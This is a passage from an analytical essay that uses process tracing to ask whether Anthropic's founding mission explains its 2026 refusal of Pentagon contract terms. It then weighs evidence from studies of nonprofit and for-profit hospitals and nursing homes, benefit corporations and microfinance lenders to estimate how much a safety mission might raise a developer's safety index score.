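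| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts. |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each prohibition. He wrote that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical for national security. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

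Amodei appears to have made the decision himself, or at least led it. He negotiated by email, and he and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met with Hegseth. The court's account mentions no vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic risked losing much more from the designation than from the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic earned that much about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026, although its revenue was much lower in February. It told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

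Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate of the measures' cost. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. From late March, a court order blocked most of the measures, so nobody knows what their full cost would have been.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but its statement, reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says the deal prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

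The main objection to OpenAI's deal was that a limit tied to the law prohibits little if the law is permissive. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy huge amounts of personal data and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's assurances about surveillance misleading at best. Within days, OpenAI amended the contract. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash* reports that the new wording explicitly prohibits domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, and requires a separate agreement for any use by the National Security Agency.

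OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to enforce than Anthropic's was. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, with its own safety software, and says this lets it check that nobody crosses its limits. Anthropic's prohibitions existed only in the contract. It couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

Google and xAI also had agreements with the Pentagon, so Hegseth's January order should have applied to them. If officials followed it consistently, both companies have had to accept "any lawful use". Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and neither Google nor xAI publicly refused as Anthropic did.

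The companies' responses roughly match how strong a claim each has to a safety founding mission. Anthropic refused, OpenAI accepted with conditions, and Google and xAI took no public stand. But the responses weren't independent. Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to domestic surveillance just before OpenAI signed, which probably helped OpenAI's critics get the contract changed. If so, part of the effect of Anthropic's mission was to change OpenAI's contract.

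### Why the government punished Anthropic

Two courts have disagreed about why the government acted. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and that Michael was still pursuing a deal after the designation. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model. Lin said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

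On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Anthropic retrains Claude for each new version, so the majority thought it could build restrictions into the model. They didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

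In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on practical grounds. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions could put soldiers at risk.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason is that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's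 models, Fortune reported.

The courts' disagreement affects what we can learn about the mission from the refusal. If the appeals court is right, refusing was enough to bring on the punishment. If Lin is right, publicity brought on the punishment, and Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract by refusing quietly. Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed both subjects with the New York Times in February. Anthropic has always campaigned publicly on AI safety, so its mission may have made refusing more damaging to the company as well as making the company more willing to accept the damage.

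OpenAI's amended contract gives Lin's explanation some support. If the new wording does what OpenAI says it does, the Pentagon accepted a limit on surveillance much like the one it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

### Anthropic's military work and the Minab strike

Anthropic never opposed military work in general. It says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks and has supported American forces since June 2024. Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. After the designation, he offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it could replace Claude.

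The company has also changed its rules before. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and all reversed this between 2024 and 2026. In the talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions. On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the version of its scaling policy that dropped the pause commitment. Anyone who thinks the mission explains the refusal has to explain why Anthropic didn't keep the pause commitment, which was much closer to the founders' original worries. Competition is a reasonable explanation, since Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping the commitment but would not lose it over one customer.

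Soon after the refusal, The Washington Post was the first to report a link between Claude and the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls on the first day of the war. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

Amodei's ignorance is plausible, since Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude. His second point is accurate too, and it shows how narrow the prohibitions are. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the 2026 AI Safety Index, told Krishan that even a mistake by Claude in choosing the target wouldn't have violated them. Anthropic's argument about reliability also applies here. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, its suggestions can also mislead a person who has little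 time to check them, so human approval reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

None of this shows that Claude contributed to the strike, and a company could sincerely want AI to be safe and still supply an army. But the refusal does not establish a general commitment to preventing harm.

### What the mission explanation requires

Process tracing tests causal explanations of single events. The researcher works out what evidence each step of an explanation should have left, then looks for it. In what political scientists call a hoop test, the researcher looks for a fact that the explanation requires. If the fact is absent, the explanation fails, but finding it proves little because rival explanations may require it too. A smoking gun is a fact that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, so finding one strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find one doesn't refute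 it.

The mission explanation passes three hoop tests:

- The prohibitions existed before the dispute. They had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start.
- Anthropic knew that refusing could be expensive. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, along with using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.
- Amodei gave the same reasons in private. In his emails to Michael he explained that Claude couldn't reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance.

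The refusal only half passes a fourth test, that the reasons should come from the founding mission. The objection to autonomous weapons passes, because Anthropic said in 2021 that it wanted to build models people could rely on, and Amodei's detailed email of January 15 based the company's proposals on how its models behave and fail. This is also the kind of evidence we would expect if the research agenda affected the decision. The objection to surveillance is about civil liberties, which the 2021 announcement didn't give as a reason for starting the company.

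The best candidate for decisive evidence that the mission caused the refusal is Anthropic's statement to the district court that removing the two prohibitions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But Anthropic made this statement in a declaration for the lawsuit, after the decision, when it had a strong incentive to present its position as a matter of principle. An internal message from February showing that the founders considered accepting the terms and decided against it because of the mission would be much stronger evidence.

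The refusal itself is also evidence, and a simple formula shows how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of refusing if the mission mattered ÷ chance of refusing if it didn't)

How strongly the refusal suggests that the mission mattered depends on how likely Anthropic was to refuse for other reasons. Someone might start with even odds that the mission mattered, and think Anthropic would have refused 60% of the time with an effective mission and 20% of the time without one. The refusal would then raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If they think Anthropic had other good reasons to refuse, and would have done so half the time without an effective mission, the probability rises only to about 55%.

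### Brand value, staff pressure and Amodei's convictions

Refusing the Pentagon's terms improved Anthropic's image. Amodei told employees that people "see us as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)". The appeals court quoted this in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court also cited an article suggesting that the lost $200 million might be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years. Anthropic had given up the less noticeable restrictions and kept the two most likely to win public sympathy, as a company protecting its brand would. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations.

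The timing is evidence against brand value as the main cause of the refusal. Anthropic kept the two prohibitions through the autumn and December, while the talks were private and giving way would have attracted little attention. It may have expected the terms to leak eventually. Even so, refusing would have been an enormous gamble for a company that mainly wanted good publicity, because Hegseth's threats put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth. The refusal's popularity is better evidence of why Anthropic could bear the consequences than of why it refused.

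Evidence from other companies gives some support to the idea that staff pressure contributed to Anthropic's refusal. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic, Townhall reports, and some later filed a brief in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such support was presumably at least as common among Anthropic's own staff. But the letter didn't stop OpenAI from doing business with the Pentagon, so staff opinion wasn't enough on its own. The district court's account doesn't mention any pressure on Amodei from his employees, though he may have anticipated it. If he did, and the mission had attracted those employees, then their influence was one of the ways the mission worked rather than a separate cause.

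Amodei's personal convictions are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. He handled the talks, wrote the essay and signed the refusal, and the surveillance objection fits his views on democracy better than it fits the company's founding documents. He also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision cost more than the Pentagon contract was worth. It follows from the same concern about authoritarian power and has much less to do with whether AI systems are safe.

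The written mission could have justified either accepting or refusing the Pentagon's terms. A director could have argued that responsible development for humanity's benefit meant staying in the Pentagon's systems, where Anthropic could influence how the military uses AI. Amodei opened his statement of refusal by calling it existentially important that democracies defend themselves with AI. So the evidence best fits the explanation that a founder with strong beliefs had enough authority to act on them. The mission probably helped by surrounding him with colleagues and investors who had already accepted that the company might turn down money. Only a similar demand under a chief executive who didn't found Anthropic would show whether the mission can lead to a refusal without him.

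## Hospitals, nursing homes and benefit corporations: mission effects in larger samples

Most American hospitals outlived their founders long ago, so they are useful for studying what a mission does without the people who wrote it. About four in five are nonprofit or government-owned, and investors own the rest. All three kinds treat the same diseases under similar rules, and researchers have compared thousands of them.

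A private nonprofit hospital can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to owners. It has to spend the money on its purpose, such as patient care, teaching or research. If that purpose affects how people run the hospital, patients should do better there than at an otherwise similar for-profit hospital.

### Deaths, staffing and bedsores

In *Does Ownership Matter?*, Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014) collected 15 systematic reviews of ownership in health care, rated only one as reliable and set aside six for major flaws. The rest include two 2002 meta-analyses, which combine many studies into a weighted average, by the Canadian physician P. J. Devereaux and colleagues. One covers hospitals and the other dialysis centres. The main meta-analysis on nursing homes, *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009), covers 82 studies. A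 newer Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, followed care home residents.

| Where | Evidence | What differed | Size of the difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, adults | 14 studies | Risk of death | 2% higher at for-profits (0.3% to 3.8%) |
| US hospitals, births | 1 study of 1.6 million patients | Risk of death around birth | 9.5% higher at for-profits (5% to 14%) |
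| US dialysis centres | 8 studies | Risk of death | 9% higher at for-profits (5% to 12%) |
| Nursing homes | Meta-analysis | Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher at nonprofits (7% to 14%) |
| Nursing homes | Meta-analysis | Odds of a bedsore | 9% lower at nonprofits (2% to 17%) |
| Australian care homes, cities | 1 study | Death rate | 13% higher at for-profits (9% to 18%) |
| Australian care homes, inner regional areas | 1 study | Death rate | 17% higher at for-profits (9% to 26%) |

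Nonprofits do better in every row, but usually only slightly. If one in ten patients dies at a nonprofit hospital, a 2% higher risk at a for-profit one means two more deaths per thousand patients. The difference in bedsores is about six per thousand residents. Nonprofit nursing homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer violations, though Comondore and colleagues found that chance could explain both differences.

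None of the American hospital studies assigned patients at random, so the nonprofits' advantage may partly come from having patients who were likelier to do well anyway. But where studies reported results with and without adjusting for how sick patients were, nonprofits looked better after the adjustment, which suggests that their patients were sicker. Unmeasured differences in illness may therefore hide part of the nonprofits' real advantage.

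Two of the hospital studies also show that controlling for a mediator can hide part of an effect. For-profit hospitals had fewer highly trained staff per bed, which is one way a profit motive could harm patients. When researchers compared hospitals with similar staffing, the estimated extra risk of death at for-profit hospitals fell from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other.

Studies of dialysis give weaker support for a mission effect. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates under both kinds of ownership among patients from 1998 to 2003. Another study, *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, found that nonprofit centres' patients went to hospital 5% less often. The difference vanished after the researchers adjusted for region, how long the owner had held the centre,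 and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. Adjusting for specialist care is reasonable because patients received it before they arrived at the centre, so the centre's ownership can't have caused it. However, the records on earlier care were incomplete, and the sample shrank by almost a third.

### Why hospital studies disagree

Karen Eggleston and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital ownership to examine why their results differ. According to Herrera and colleagues' summary of the review, 25 of the studies compared deaths at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. One favoured for-profits, one favoured nonprofits, and 23 found no clear difference. Their results depended mostly on where the data came from, and perhaps also on the period and region. Studies using data from the 1980s tended to find a wider gap.

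That count and the 2% figure from the meta-analysis could both be right. A single study often can't detect a 2% difference, so 23 unclear results are about what one would expect if the difference were real and small. Pooling the studies can reveal such a difference, but it can't remove a bias they share, and many of them relied on the same database from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

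Newer studies haven't settled whether nonprofits provide better care than for-profits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits, but that the for-profits' patients were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in Sweden.

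For-profit and nonprofit hospitals differ much more in how well staff think they can do their jobs. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing levels weren't safe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. The heart attack study covered different hospitals and patients, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest caution in ranking AI developers by their practices, because a large difference in practices may come with little or no measurable difference in harm.

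### What happens when a hospital changes its status

A hospital's conversion is better evidence than a comparison of different hospitals at one point in time, because the converting hospital keeps its building, its town and most of its history. Researchers can also use difference-in-differences, as with OpenAI, but with hundreds of hospitals in both the converted and unconverted groups.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 American hospitals that switched to for-profit status in the 2000s with 631 control hospitals. They looked at the two years before and the two years after each conversion, leaving out the year of the switch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the controls, Healthcare Dive reported. Conversion made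 no detectable difference to death rates, quality of care or the share of poor and minority patients. Jha said in Harvard Gazette's *hospitals converting to for profit status show better financial health* (2014) that focusing on profit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

Two years may be too short for much harm to patients to appear. A new owner can cut a budget in a month, but old equipment and the loss of experienced nurses may take longer to harm patients. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* also reports that earlier research, mostly on conversions in the 1990s, was less reassuring.

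The main weakness of the study is that hospitals don't convert at random. Many convert after years of poor finances, when they might otherwise close. If new money at such a hospital reduced deaths by 2% while the profit motive increased them by 2%, researchers would find no change, even though losing the mission did harm. OpenAI's restructuring also came with new capital, so its effect is hard to isolate for the same reason.

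Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, try to get around this. They followed 5,064 hospitals that began as private nonprofits or government hospitals, 509 of which converted between 1991 and 2019. Some states require an attorney general or health agency to approve conversions, and these laws changed at different times. Whether a hospital converted therefore depended partly on its state's laws, which had nothing to do with its own finances. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument, and in its simplest form the calculation is:

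effect of converting = difference in outcome between states ÷ difference in the share of hospitals that convert

For example, suppose 12% of hospitals convert in states with weak laws and 2% in states with strict ones, and emergency room spending is 1% lower in the states with weak laws. If the laws affect spending only through conversions, the whole difference comes from the 10% of hospitals that converted because of weak laws, so those hospitals cut their emergency room spending by about 10% on average.

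Herpfer and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method and found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The hospitals also did more profitable surgery and cut social work and the intensive care beds used by trauma and psychiatric patients, and their patients became less satisfied.

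Joynt's team found no fall in the share of poor patients, so the two studies partly disagree. The estimate based on the law applies only to hospitals whose conversion depended on it. A hospital that would have converted under any law, perhaps because it was about to close, might have changed less or even improved. Using the law as an instrument also can't separate the effect of profit status from the effects of other changes that come with conversion. More than half of the converting hospitals were independent before conversion, but only 17% remained so afterwards. Joining a chain may have caused some of the cuts.

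The study also found that when a converted hospital saw fewer emergency patients, nearby nonprofits saw more and their costs rose, so those nonprofits would make a poor comparison group.

### When private equity buys a nursing home

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied a different change of owner, to private equity firms. These firms usually buy a company partly with borrowed money and aim to sell it at a profit within several years. Between 2000 and 2017, they bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States. The study used records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays, usually after hospital treatment.

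In a before-and-after comparison, patients' risk of dying during their stay or the following 90 days rose by about 2% after private equity bought a nursing home. But the homes admitted patients with fewer health problems after the purchase, which made their results look better than they were. The researchers therefore used patients' distance from a private equity home as an instrument, because patients tend to pick a nearby home and distance has little to do with how sick they are. This method showed an 11% increase in deaths, or one or two more deaths per 100 patients if 15 would otherwise die.

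Other changes fit the result. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Ratings from government inspectors and other official sources fell, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. However, some patients seem to have done slightly better, and homes kept or increased the number of registered nurses for the sickest patients. The method accounts for which patients go to which home, but only partly for which homes private equity firms choose to buy.

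The 11% figure for nursing homes and the roughly zero figure for converted hospitals measure different things. The nursing homes were for-profit both before and after, so the sale strengthened an existing profit motive and added debt but didn't remove a charitable mission. The hospitals in Joynt's study gave up nonprofit status, but many were in trouble and may have gained money they badly needed. Hospital patients also have doctors who can send them elsewhere, while nursing home patients are often too frail or confused to judge their care or leave. The average nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, so the people choosing a home mostly aren't the ones paying for it.

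This suggests that for AI developers, being for-profit may matter less than how hard the owners push for profit and who can notice when quality falls. A for-profit company with patient owners and demanding customers could behave better than a nonprofit that is short of money.

### How nonprofits respond to money

A mission's effect should be most visible when the mission conflicts with financial incentives. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested this using a change in California's hospital payments that suddenly made many poor patients profitable to treat. A hospital run mainly for its mission should have responded differently from one run mainly for profit.

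Private nonprofit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit hospitals, and Duggan concluded that the people running the nonprofits were "no more altruistic". Only public hospitals behaved differently, which Duggan attributes to a soft budget constraint. The government that owns a public hospital may cover its losses, and can cut its own contribution when the hospital receives extra money. The extra spending didn't improve poor patients' health.

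This is probably the strongest evidence here against the idea that a mission changes behaviour, because all the hospitals faced the same incentive at once. But treating poor patients for more money serves both a charitable mission and a profit motive, so it's unsurprising that both kinds of hospital wanted those patients. A refusal to take money would be more informative, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to that.

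Nonprofit hospitals have to provide some services to keep their federal tax exemption, and Herpfer and colleagues found that hospitals cut those services after converting to for-profit status. They describe the tax code as a form of governance, and estimate that the public gets back roughly as much in community services as it gives nonprofit hospitals in support. Nonprofit hospitals may therefore provide these services largely because they are subsidized to do so. Hospitals that converted also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees.

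### Founders' plans in Silicon Valley

Few hospitals are young, so we can learn little about founders from studying them. The sociologists James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. They asked founders how they had first imagined their company as a workplace. Some wanted to hire stars and leave them alone, some wanted loyalty and a family feeling, and others wanted clear rules and job descriptions.

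These early ideas lasted. Companies whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy later had more managers and administrators than otherwise similar companies, especially those built on loyalty. Companies that switched to a different model lost more of their staff, often the longest-serving. All the companies were in one region, so national differences can't explain the results. This makes the study the closest evidence for the claim that founders have a lasting effect on AI developers.

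The study has two main weaknesses. Founders described their original plans from memory and may have adjusted the story to fit the company they ended up with. Also, a plan for managing people is easier to keep than a promise to pause development, which could lose a developer its place in the market. Anthropic may well keep its founders' habits of hiring and publishing for decades without keeping their willingness to give up revenue.

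### Benefit corporations and small loans

Nonprofit status strictly limits what a hospital's owners can take. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a looser legal form, so evidence on those companies would be more relevant, but most of it concerns funding and paperwork rather than conduct. The law professors Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in 2021 that venture capital firms had invested in hundreds of them, so Anthropic is far from the only company to attract investors despite a stated public purpose. An earlier survey by the law professor Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he checked had published the public benefit report that state law required. This suggests that the legal form alone does little to make companies meet even their easiest obligations under it.

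Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, are a useful test of whether organisations drift from their missions as money comes in. Critics feared that commercial lenders would move towards richer customers, since one large loan costs less to manage than ten small ones. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied several hundred lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008 and found no general drift, as the average loan had not grown across the industry. But lenders that earned more per customer tended to make larger loans, as the critics would expect.

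Loan size is only a rough measure of how poor the customers are, and the data covered only lenders rated by an outside agency, which were probably better run than most. Still, this result and the hospital figures count against the view that commercial pressure always destroys a mission. Only about 10% of the hospitals in the study by Herpfer and colleagues converted in almost 30 years. Strict approval laws may have helped keep conversions rare. In most places no such law protects an AI developer's purpose, although attorneys general did bargain with OpenAI.

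### What carries over to AI developers

Nonprofit status limits what an organization can do with its profits but doesn't commit it to safety. A nonprofit hospital may have been founded by nuns, a university or a town council with no special interest in preventing accidents. A mission aimed directly at safety could have a bigger effect on safety. But a nonprofit can't legally pay its surplus to shareholders, while a company with a safety mission usually can, so the company's purpose has weaker protection.

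Health researchers can also count deaths, while the AI Safety Index has no comparable outcome to check its grades against. If the hospital evidence applies to AI developers, a safety mission's effect on practices will look larger than its effect on outcomes.

Differences in regulation could make a mission matter more or less for AI developers than for hospitals and nursing homes. Hospitals and nursing homes have faced inspections, licensing and payment rules for decades, which force careless owners to meet a minimum standard. Rules for frontier AI are new and limited, so founders have more room to be careful or careless, and a mission might matter more. But nonprofit hospitals lived up to their purpose partly because of the tax code, and a benefit corporation gets no tax exemption for testing its models well.

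To estimate how large an effect to expect on the index, it helps to express these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much organisations or people typically differ. The nine developers' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. Using only this figure, and not which developer scored what, the health evidence translates roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Gap in standard deviations | Same gap in index points |
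|---|---|---|
| Deaths at US hospitals (2% higher) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deaths at US dialysis centres (9% higher) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Deaths at Australian care homes (13% to 17% higher) | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Quality ratings of German nursing homes | At most 0.35 | At most 0.30 |
| US nurses who call their staffing unsafe (71% and 54%) | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The German figure comes from *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, which covers 10,168 homes. Price and profit status together explained about 3% of the variation in quality. If profit status accounted for all of that, the correlation would be √0.03 ≈ 0.17, or a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The real gap is smaller because price explained some of the variation. Nonprofits' advantage was mostly among the cheaper homes.

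The last two rows are more useful here because, like the index, they measure practices and ratings. Deaths depend mainly on how ill people are when they arrive, so even an important difference in care produces only a small difference in deaths, measured in standard deviations. But the figures for nurses and German homes each come from a single point in time, and part of each gap probably reflects advantages that the higher-scoring group already had.

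Before looking at any AI company, then, one might reasonably guess that a safety mission adds about 0.2 points to a developer's score. Nursing homes are very different from AI laboratories, so a wide 95% range, from −0.6 to 1.0, seems fair. That would put the chance that a mission helps at all at about 69%. The guess of 0.2 is above the sceptic's starting point of zero in the earlier calculation with the index scores, but below the believer's starting point of one full point, which was about three times the largest gap in the table.
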